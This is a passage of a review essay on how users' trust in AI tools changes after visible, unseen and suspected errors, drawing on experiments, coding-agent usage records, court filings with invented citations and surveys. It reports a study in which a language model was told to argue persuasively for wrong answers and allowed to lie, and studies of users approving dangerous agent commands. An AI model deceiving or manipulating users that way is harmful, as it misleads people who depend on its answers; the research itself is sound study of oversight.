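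Dreyfuss and Raux then ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so a typical failure is a good answer to the wrong question. The 905 participants, who were parents or hoped to become one, each saw five real exchanges. The first three answers were helpful and the last two were useless.

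Some of the useless answers were stranger than others. For example, when a user asked which brand of car seat to buy, one answer explained where in the car to install the seat and another recommended baby food. Other parents had rated the answers in each pair as equally unhelpful, but trust fell 75 percent further among participants who saw the stranger answers.

Their behaviour changed too. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the stranger failures, 39 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second used it, or about 6 people and 15 people. These numbers are so small that the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the result is rare evidence that the kind of failure people see in an experiment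 can affect what they do afterwards.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the participants were wrong to read so much into the strange answers, because the chatbot was very accurate overall. One of the researchers told the podcast Colloquy that 95 percent of its answers were helpful. But the participants could not have known this. Two of the five answers they saw were useless, eight times the rate the interview implies, so a large fall in trust was a fair response to that sample. The difference between the groups is harder to justify, but someone who knows nothing about how a chatbot works could reasonably take a bizarre answer as a sign of a deeper fault.

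The errors that alarm users most may nevertheless be the least dangerous. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will notice at once and lose only a few seconds. But a plausible answer with the wrong weight limit could put a child at risk, and the parent might never find out. If users judge tools mainly by their absurd mistakes, they may abandon a tool whose errors are obvious but harmless for one whose errors they can't see.

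Anthis and colleagues expected to find the same pattern with diagrams, but they mostly didn't. Half of their participants saw errors on the simplest diagrams and half on the most complex. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings of how useful AI would be fell slightly more after errors on simple diagrams. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, though, those who had seen five errors on simple diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on complex ones. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

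One likely reason for the different results is that people could draw any of the diagrams without much trouble, whereas the mathematics problems varied widely in difficulty, with error rates from about 9 to 77 percent among people. Another is that the diagram errors followed a simple pattern. Anthis and colleagues suggest that users may accept a tool with strange weaknesses as long as they can tell where those weaknesses are. People rely on pocket calculators, for example, which can multiply huge numbers but can't hold a conversation. This idea fits the plant simulations, in which constant faults did less damage than unpredictable ones.

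A tool's presentation may also affect how far people generalise. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people repeatedly gave mathematics problems to either a human or an AI system and saw whether each answer was right. The AI was better than the human on hard problems and worse on easy ones. When it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of participants ended up giving it both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The share who made the best choice, using the AI only for hard problems, rose from 55 percent with the chatbot to 73 percent with the black box. An earlier sample had not shown that improvement, so the finding is tentative, but it suggests that a humanlike manner can encourage people to expect humanlike strengths and weaknesses.

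### Visible errors, short sessions and small stakes

In nearly all these experiments, participants either learned immediately that an answer was wrong or could easily see that it was. This probably exaggerates how much distrust errors cause in ordinary use, where users mistake many wrong answers for right ones. Immediate feedback on correct answers may partly offset this exaggeration by helping trust recover. In the betting game, participants learned whenever an answer was right, while a wary chatbot user may have to look up each answer to confirm it.

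The short sessions probably exaggerate distrust as well. Martell and colleagues' participants had seen only two correct answers before the error. By the wholesaler's formula, a failure at that point raises the expected error rate by 15 percentage points, far more than it would after a long good run. Participants also had little time to forget the error. Complacency had almost no time to develop, so these experiments can't show whether users who become more careful after a failure are still careful a month later. But the experiments may also miss some of the shock of a failure after a very long good run, if surprise matters as much as some of the research on gambles suggests.

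Most participants also had no way to check an output. Dhuliawala and colleagues first tried real trivia questions, but some people looked up the answers to win more money, which the researchers regarded as misconduct, so they switched to fictional questions. Outside an experiment, looking up the answer would be the right thing to do. People who can't check outputs can respond to an error only by trusting the tool less, betting less or leaving, so the results probably overstate how many would give up a tool whose outputs they could check.

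The small stakes probably have the opposite effect. Participants in the diagram experiment could lose at most 50 cents on a bid, and the military base in the image experiment was imaginary. A lawyer who has paid a fine, or a patient who has taken the wrong dose, would presumably react more strongly and remember the failure for longer. The larger differences in the imaginary military setting also suggest that people react more strongly when the stakes are higher. But higher stakes should also make people check more before anything goes wrong, so a small-stakes experiment may understate both how careful users are and how upset they become.

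## Experiments in which the AI tool's failure goes unseen

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, usually nobody tells the user. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in four experiments.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated how sure they were of each answer. They got only about half of the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor in short text chats and answered each one again. The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible and allowed to lie.

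In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people then switched to the model's answer.

| Experiment | Did people see the right answers? | Average confidence in their own fifth answer | Model always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
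|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |

People learned whether to trust the model when they got feedback, but without feedback the model's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer to people who had originally chosen the right one. A model that had been consistently wrong persuaded 48 percent of them, and one that had been consistently right persuaded 38 percent. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and it means only that people couldn't tell bad advice from good.

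Even with feedback, some people learned slowly. In the first experiment, 61 percent followed a model they had just seen fail four times out of four. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure of their own answers. But when a question has two possible answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the opposite answer.

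People without feedback detected some of the errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81 percent of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48 percent if it was not. Yet hearing four false arguments did not make them more suspicious in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor is unreliable. Similarly, when the participants who judged images with AI help strongly suspected that a recommendation was wrong, it barely affected how they treated the next one. Suspected failures may therefore change reliance much less than confirmed ones.

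### A first failure after four correct answers

The first experiment also includes a test of a first failure, with 24 people. The model was right in four conversations with each person and then argued for a false answer in the fifth. It persuaded 23 of them (96 percent), though with so few people, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 79 percent.

This result is less alarming than it looks. Participants were especially unsure about the fifth question, and someone guessing between two answers will be wrong half the time. After four correct answers and no errors, the wholesaler's formula gives an expected error rate of about 17 percent, so following the model was the better choice. Participants were also told not to look anything up, so they could check the answer only by thinking about it or questioning the model.

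The model's instructions to persuade probably also mattered. A chatbot that is wrong by accident may hedge, or back down when the user objects, but this one rarely conceded. In the third experiment, some people saw only a one-line hint giving the model's answer without any argument. Across all the groups, hints persuaded 17 percent of people and conversations persuaded 42 percent. The 96 percent figure is therefore best read as what a fluent model instructed to persuade can achieve with people who have little basis for judging its answers.

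The result also doesn't show that four good answers had made people complacent. In the second experiment, where people never learned whether the model had been right, about 90 percent followed it whatever its record. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". If so, the good record preserved people's trust but added little to it.

In the third experiment, with about 50 people in each group, the model contradicted a correct answer that participants were almost certain of. When feedback had confirmed the model's perfect record, 67 percent gave up their answer, compared with 38 percent when the record was just as good but participants got no feedback. So a visible run of successes can make people more vulnerable to the first failure. But the difference may have another cause. In two of the four earlier conversations, the model had corrected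 an answer the participant was confident of, and the feedback showed that the participant was wrong. That could have shaken people's confidence in themselves as much as it raised their trust in the model.

The fourth experiment compared the model with human advisors who received the same instructions to persuade. Across all five conversations, the model persuaded people 83 percent of the time and the humans 65 percent. In the last conversation, a model that had been right half the time persuaded 35 percentage points fewer people than one that had always been right. For human advisors, the difference was only 6 points and could have been chance. This partly supports the claim that people hold errors against machines more than against other people. But the humans often explained even correct answers badly, so they may not have gotten credit for a good record. The model that had been right half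 the time also still persuaded slightly more people than the humans who had always been right.

All four experiments ended after the fifth conversation, so participants had no chance to change their behaviour after the first failure. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, and five conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for months of use. The experiments are much stronger evidence that people need feedback to recognise a bad advisor than evidence of how people treat a good one that occasionally fails.

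### What a missed error does to trust

Users who miss an error should trust a tool about as much as if it had made none. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 online workers. Each worker saw an image, a short description of a social situation and an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had added a contradiction or an invented detail, or left out a step. Workers reported whether they saw an error, then rated how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments on a seven-point scale.

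| Explanation | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 3.23 |
| Error that the reader missed | 3.12 |
| Error that the reader noticed | 1.99 |

People who missed the error trusted the system almost as much as people who received an error-free explanation. Noticing an error was associated with a drop in trust of more than a point. A company whose surveys show steady trust therefore cannot tell from those results whether its tool is making few errors or its users are missing them.

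People caught 69 percent of contradictions and 66 percent of invented details but only 39 percent of missing steps, and they caught fewer errors overall when the wording was confident. To spot a missing step, a reader has to work out what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is visible on the page. Park and colleagues also examined explanations from six AI models and found that missing steps were the most common flaw. The errors that users notice may therefore be unrepresentative of the errors a tool makes.

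Park and colleagues could not randomly assign people to notice an error, so noticing may not have caused the whole drop in trust. Agreeing with the verdict might have led some people both to read the reasoning less carefully and to trust the system more, and trust was in fact very strongly correlated with agreement. Some readers may also have thought a missing step was too obvious to need stating, and leaving out such a step is hard to call a mistake in a moral argument. On the other hand, the researchers asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error. People who read an explanation at work, without being asked that question, would probably catch fewer errors.

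### Cognitive surrender

Puzzles, unlike moral judgments, have an answer key. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Anyone can find the error in seconds by adding up the two prices.

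In the first study, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation either way. Participants received no feedback.

People who worked alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. The chatbot figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people chose not to consult it. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

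The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were intuitive ones, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake on their own. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also inferred a lack of scrutiny from participants' answers, without observing how they read the chatbot's explanations. Some participants may have thought about a wrong explanation and found it convincing, or looked at it without taking it in, as some of the life-support students seem to have done.

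Surrender may also be reasonable. People with access to the chatbot solved about 51 percent of the puzzles overall, more than those without it, even though half of its answers were false, because it helped more when it was right than it hurt when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever the error rate, they would be better off without the chatbot only if it was wrong more than about 64 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But people followed wrong answers nearly as readily as right ones, which would be a problem wherever one error does much more harm than one correct answer does good.

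The chatbot also made people more confident. Average confidence was 77 percent among those with access to it and 65 percent among those without, and confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. Someone who checks only when unsure might therefore check less after reading a wrong answer than they would have before asking.

In another study, with 450 people online, Shaw and Nave tried to reduce surrender. Half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

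| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle when working alone | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with rewards and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones. Their trust was better calibrated, since a general loss of trust would have made them reject more of both. This result also addresses a possible objection to the work of Jones and colleagues, that people without a reward have little reason to think hard. Even with rewards and feedback, though, people who consulted the chatbot followed more than half of its wrong answers, and they did much worse when it was wrong than they did alone.

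Shaw and Nave tested rewards and feedback only together, so either could have produced most of the effect. This matters for providers because a company can easily pay its staff for accuracy, but it can give prompt feedback on every answer only if somebody already knows the right answers. In that case, it would have little need for the tool. Errors were also common in this study. Someone who got feedback on 500 answers and found one mistake would get much less practice at telling good answers from bad.

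### What predicts checking

When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they found that people who had the right answer were harder to mislead the more confident they were. Their statistical model predicts that the AI would mislead 82 percent of those who were 50 percent confident and 60 percent of those who were 90 percent confident. Among people who had the wrong answer, confidence made little difference, and the AI could correct most of them.

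People who were confident in a particular answer were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were not. Confidence was also a poor guide to who was right, because 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The study used questions chosen for their difficulty, so the figure would be lower for an accountant working on familiar tax rules. Still, someone who checks only the answers that feel wrong will miss the errors that match their own misconceptions.

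Enjoying effortful thinking may help more than expertise. In both sets of experiments, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying such thinking were less easily misled. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test also followed fewer wrong answers, while people with more trust in AI followed more. These are correlations, and none of the questionnaires measured whether people checked the AI's answers. In a further study, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers, about three times in four with or without the limit.

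In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. The researchers planted plausible false information in the chatbot's answers and checked the finished work for it. People who let little of it through tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit text after pasting it. Those who let more through often skipped the initial reading, copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot's answers.

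Some people hesitated over a false answer, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the answer anyway. The follow-up would have looked like a check to an observer, and perhaps to the user, but a chatbot can defend its own mistakes. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the model was instructed to hold its position. When it argued for a false answer against someone who had started with the right one, it gave way only 11 percent of the time. Looking up the claim in an independent source is a much better test than asking the chatbot again.

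A provider could in principle use such behaviour to decide when to remind a user to check, and Liu and colleagues suggest something similar. However, their results don't show that changing the behaviour would help, because a person who understands the task well may both read it more carefully and spot more errors. The participants also had a time limit and instructions to use the chatbot, which made some copying almost inevitable.

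Accountability gives people a reason to look for errors. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments in which a total of 1,370 people imagined using AI in service jobs. In one, participants prepared social media posts for a clothing shop that had given them a few facts to include, such as free shipping on orders over $50. Some were told that they were responsible for verifying everything the AI wrote and submitting it to a manager for review. Across the experiments, people with less responsibility for checking were more complacent, and this made them more likely to approve AI output that contained errors.

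Complacent people were also less inclined to act on wrong output when they were accountable for the result than when they were accountable for following a procedure. Le and Kunz argue that people can mistake compliance with the procedure for careful evaluation. The hospital's rule about opening patient records carries the same risk. Complacent people were less willing to check when they and their colleagues depended on one another. The Washington lawyer and the colleagues who filed his brief may be an example.

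Participants in these experiments imagined a job, and several of the measures concerned what they were willing or inclined to do, so the effects at work may be smaller. The group with more accountability was also explicitly told to verify the output, and that instruction alone might have helped. Le and Kunz use "complacency" to mean deliberately neglecting to check, whatever the tool's past performance, so their results provide little evidence about how a long run of good answers reduces vigilance. Accountability is also not enough by itself, since some lawyers file invented citations even though they answer to judges for every citation they file.

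### Correct answers mistaken for failures

Users also sometimes find fault with correct output. In the study of moral reasoning, 15.5 percent of people reported an error in an explanation that had none. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 7.3 percent of its correct answers.

Rejecting correct answers becomes a relatively more important mistake as tools improve. If a tool were right 99 percent of the time and its users rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as in that study, about 97 percent of the answers they rejected would be correct. People would probably adjust to a better tool and reject less, but the calculation shows how easily false alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are rare.

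Researchers who test AI models can blame the model for faults in the test or the grading. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 physics questions from a well-known expert-written test. The AI model's answers to 98 of them had originally been marked wrong. The audit attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the test, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model.

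Those questions are far harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, and a test with that many faulty questions is a less reliable standard than a published tax table. But people can also mistake a correct answer for a failure in an office. Suppose an accountant makes a mistake in 3 calculations out of 100, and her AI tool in 1 out of 100. When their figures differ, the mistake is about three times as likely to be hers. If she assumes the tool is wrong, she will usually submit the wrong figure and trust the tool less even though it was right. She can't tell from the difference alone which figure is wrong, so she needs to check the tax rule and the original receipts.

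## Records of real use and surveys: what users do and what they say

People at work have deadlines, habits and reputations that most volunteers in an experiment lack. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua came closer to real working conditions by hiring 181 freelance recruiters at their usual rates. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

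Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with an AI tool that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The recruiters learned the right answer after each of the first 12 applications, then judged the remaining 32 without feedback. The table shows adjusted averages for those 32.

| Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
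|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| More than 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concluded that people with a better AI made less effort, but a mediocre tool may instead have made people work harder. Recruiters with the 85 percent tool followed it more often than those with the 75 percent tool and spent 11 seconds less on each application, but they took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The group with the weakest tool was the unusual one, taking half as long again. All the groups opened about eight sections of each application, so the extra time probably went on reading and thinking.

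The extra effort made little difference to accuracy. The gap between 75 and 74 percent correct could easily be chance, although the group with the weaker tool did somewhat better on a scale that also counted how confident recruiters were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85 percent tool would have done much better by accepting all its recommendations. He also notes that the descriptions of the two tools differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. The better tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

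The recruiters with the nearly perfect tool were the closest match to people whose AI rarely fails. They knew how accurate it was and had seen it succeed in practice rounds, yet they rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations, and nearly all of those rejections were mistakes. Perhaps they felt that clients were paying for their judgement and expected them to use it.

The table's 53 percent figure for the weakest tool should be treated with caution. A recruiter who ignored that tool completely would still agree with it about 61 percent of the time, if the recruiter's mistakes were unrelated to the tool's. Either recruiters deliberately went against the tool, or the measure counts something narrower than agreement.

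### More automatic approval, more interruptions

The largest records of how people supervise AI over months come from coding agents, which write and run computer code for a user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used the company's own agent, Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action unless users changed the settings, and users could interrupt it while it worked.

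People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

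Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A beginner who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it runs, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are checking where it is most useful, because most actions are harmless and reading every one takes attention away from the few that matter.

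But the same figures would appear if experienced users had become complacent. Of two programmers who both let the agent run and interrupt 9 turns in 100, one might read the changes as they appear and stop the agent when it edits the wrong file, while the other might leave for ten minutes, then stop it because it is taking too long. Across all users, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 percent occurred because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. If those shares also hold for experienced users, they supply context or a correction in about 3 turns out of 100. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns contain a mistake.

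Some of the rise in interruptions may also come from the settings. Once users stop approving each action, they can stop one only by interrupting, so they could be refusing no more actions than before. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cautiously concluded that experienced users grant more freedom but do not intervene much more often.

The experienced users were also an unusual group. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who stopped using the agent after a bad failure never reached 750 sessions. The records can therefore show how habits change among people who kept using the agent, but they leave out the users whose distrust was strongest.

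Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less is a sensible response to a better tool, but we can't tell from the success rate whether staff still caught the remaining errors.

### Would users notice a dangerous action?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent for coding work. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

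This resembles a first failure after a run of harmless requests, and the testers needed only to read the command on the screen. The result fits the attentional account of complacency well, but the decline may partly reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt, since people who approve everything immediately get through more prompts. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. Nothing bad happened when they approved the command, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved after learning of their mistake.

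Anthropic found that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in ordinary use. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because nearly all of the requested actions may be safe. Users rejected far more of the agent's plans, 39 percent. A plan is a natural place to check, but people may also reject a sound one because they want something else. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly.

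On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. A rise in automatic approval after that date is weak evidence of rising trust, because many users will have kept the new setting.

Programmers can also skip the individual steps and check the finished code, and some evidence hints that many do. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 sessions in which only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into the final version. Some of the rest was probably routine revision, but users of these agents evidently see a lot of output that they don't keep. Their experience is therefore a poor model for that of someone who gets one bad answer in several hundred.

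How thoroughly people check finished code depends on their role in the project. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted changes made by coding agents. Core developers, who do most of a project's work, reviewed the changes more deeply than peripheral developers, who tended to accept changes even when verification was incomplete. Core developers may know better what to look for, or care more because they will have to maintain the code.

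Past failures may also affect where people want to check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who had stepped in because an agent went beyond its instructions were more likely to want it to pause when it departed from the plan. The study found no such link for risky commands. This partly supports the idea that experience improves the placement of checks, but the finding concerns what developers want an agent to do, and those who want a pause may not read carefully when one comes.

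Checking should also depend on the stakes. Anthropic's February analysis included agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. The drop is worrying if complex tasks have more room for serious mistakes, but complexity is a rough guide to harm, and only 0.8 percent of all actions appeared irreversible. The checking rule gives a programmer little reason to prevent an error that can be undone in a minute.

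### Invented citations after the publicity

Court filings show how lawyers behaved after a famous failure. The two New York lawyers who relied on cases invented by ChatGPT in 2023 paid a $5,000 penalty. By June 2026, other courts had cited the ruling against them 289 times by Lexis's count, according to UNC Law Library. The problem has persisted, which suggests that reading about a stranger's failure is not enough to make lawyers check AI-generated citations.

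The number of recorded court cases involving AI hallucinations has grown. Vaquill counted the American cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October. The monthly average rose from about 17 in 2025 to about 39 in 2026. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the worldwide total for all parties at 712 at the end of 2025, and that total had roughly tripled by October 2026. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) recorded the hundredth suspected or confirmed case that month.

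The figures for lawyers are a fairer test than the total, because about 59 percent of the American cases involve people representing themselves, who may never have heard of the New York ruling. Lawyers have had news coverage, court orders, ethics opinions and training courses, and Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite them all.

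But these counts can't show whether lawyers check more or less than they used to. The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with an unchecked false citation × chance that a court finds it and writes about it

Only the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a false citation measures carelessness. American cases involving lawyers rose 26-fold between 2024 and the first nine months or so of 2026. If courts were equally good at catching errors in both periods, that share fell by about half if lawyers used AI for fifty times as many filings, but more than doubled if they used it for only ten times as many. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for invented cases, which would increase the count even if nothing else had changed.

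Nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Charlotin says the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all AI use in court. The counts don't rule out that thousands of lawyers read the New York story and have checked every citation since.

A random audit would be much more informative. Researchers could run an automated reference checker, like the one Charlotin has built, on a few thousand filings drawn at random from before and after a widely reported sanction. They could then measure the share of filings with false citations, including those nobody had complained about. They would also need to know which filings involved AI, perhaps from courts that require lawyers to declare it.

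Some lawyers have cited fake cases twice. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group who filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. The lawyer in the New York foreclosure appeal did much the same. These examples show that even a humiliating failure doesn't guarantee that a lawyer will check the next time. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because a lawyer who checks everything after one embarrassment doesn't make the news again.

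### What users say

Surveys can reach people who experienced failures that left no public record. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Most of the questions let participants answer in their own words. Of the 187 who used generative AI tools, 68 percent said they had experienced a hallucination (a plausible but false output), 18 percent said they hadn't and 14 percent were unsure.

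Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49 percent of participants said it was unchanged, 20 percent reported a slight loss and 31 percent a large one. Some people had been sceptical from the start, so unchanged trust doesn't necessarily mean complacency. A large loss may also be reasonable for someone who had trusted the tool too much, and one participant recalled having "almost naively" expected correct answers.

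Only 11 percent of participants described matching their trust to the task. One trusted the tool completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70 to 80 percent when the answer had to be correct. A larger share, 25 percent, said that their checking depended on the consequences of an error. Others may have done either without mentioning it, since nobody had to answer every question.

The survey itself also lowered some people's trust. It included an example of a hallucination, and at least two participants appear to have learned from the example that such errors happen. One wrote, "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This reaction is reasonable for someone who had been counting unchecked answers as correct, like the wholesaler with her price quotes. The 31 percent therefore includes people who lost trust because of the survey rather than a failure in their own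 use.

Thirty-eight percent said they always verified what the tool told them, 51 percent said they sometimes did, and 11 percent said they never did. Ryser and colleagues contrast these figures with larger surveys. In one by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66 percent of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on AI too much. In another, by the accounting firm EY, fewer than a third of users said they regularly checked AI output, including 27 percent of users in Germany.

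The KPMG figure of 66 percent is close to the German and Swiss answers. If 38 percent of those respondents always check, the other 62 percent must sometimes use an answer unchecked. Similar answers can therefore lead to one headline saying most users are careless and another saying most are careful. The EY figure suggests less checking, but Ryser and colleagues recruited through a university and LinkedIn and may have attracted unusually careful people.

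### Why people lose trust and keep using AI

About half of the participants in the hallucination survey said they had lost trust, but few said they used AI less. Two had cut back to using it only as a supporting tool or something similar, and some had gone back to ordinary web searches. Another wrote, "It made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less." Meanwhile, the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Trust can fall while use continues or grows, for at least three reasons.

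One possible explanation is that people have learned that the tool makes mistakes and now keep it for tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to find. This fits the participants whose trust depended on the task and the programmers who examined plans more critically than routine commands. The court filings are evidence against it, because lawyers have strong reasons to check and can do so in minutes. The low rate at which testers refused dangerous commands is also evidence against it, although the testers had little at stake.

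Another possibility is that people distrust the tool but have no good alternative, perhaps because their employer requires it or they couldn't meet a deadline without it. These studies offer little direct evidence for this, and some against it. Experienced programmers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) generally enjoyed using agents as long as they stayed in control. One who could have worked without them said, "there is no way I'll EVER go back to coding by hand". But people who resent a tool their employer imposes might be less likely to take part in a study of expert users.

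The third explanation is that survey answers are a poor guide to behaviour. Some participants in the hallucination survey said they always verified AI output but also admitted to accepting its summaries uncritically. The word "trust" is also ambiguous. An accountant who believes a chatbot is right 99 times in 100 might still say she doesn't trust it, meaning only that she wouldn't file a tax return without checking.

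Programmers' accounts of their own checking are also hard to reconcile with the records, though they don't flatly contradict them. The experienced programmers said they validated everything their agents produced. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57 percent of developers said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. Yet Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found little supervision in more than 80 percent of long-running turns, and Claude Code users approved nearly every permission prompt. These sources cover different people, and someone who watches attentively and sees nothing wrong leaves no trace in a log. A programmer can also approve every command without scrutiny and then test the finished code thoroughly.

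Of the three explanations, unreliable survey answers have the best support on the question of checking, because some people contradicted themselves within a single survey. Calibrated use probably also explains part of the gap, especially for everyday questions. The lack of alternatives remains largely untested. All three explanations can apply to the same person. She might check tax figures carefully, use a tool she dislikes because her office bought it, and exaggerate how often she compares its summaries with the originals.

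A repeated survey of AI users can show a clear trend even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 100 enthusiasts rate their trust in AI at 8 out of 10, and a year later 100 sceptics who rate theirs at 4 have also started using it. Average trust among users falls from 8 to 6 while the number of users doubles, although nobody's trust has fallen. Researchers can rule this out only by questioning the same people repeatedly.

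To tell the other explanations apart, they would have to combine those answers with records of what the same people did, as Ryser and colleagues also suggest. The records would differ depending on which explanation was correct.

| Explanation | When an error becomes more costly | When people gain an equally good alternative | When researchers compare answers with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated use | People check more | They keep AI for the tasks it does well | The two largely agree |
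| Lack of alternatives | People check more if they have time | Those with the least trust leave | The two largely agree |
| Answers that don't reflect behaviour | People say they check more but don't | Many who say they distrust AI stay | The two often disagree |

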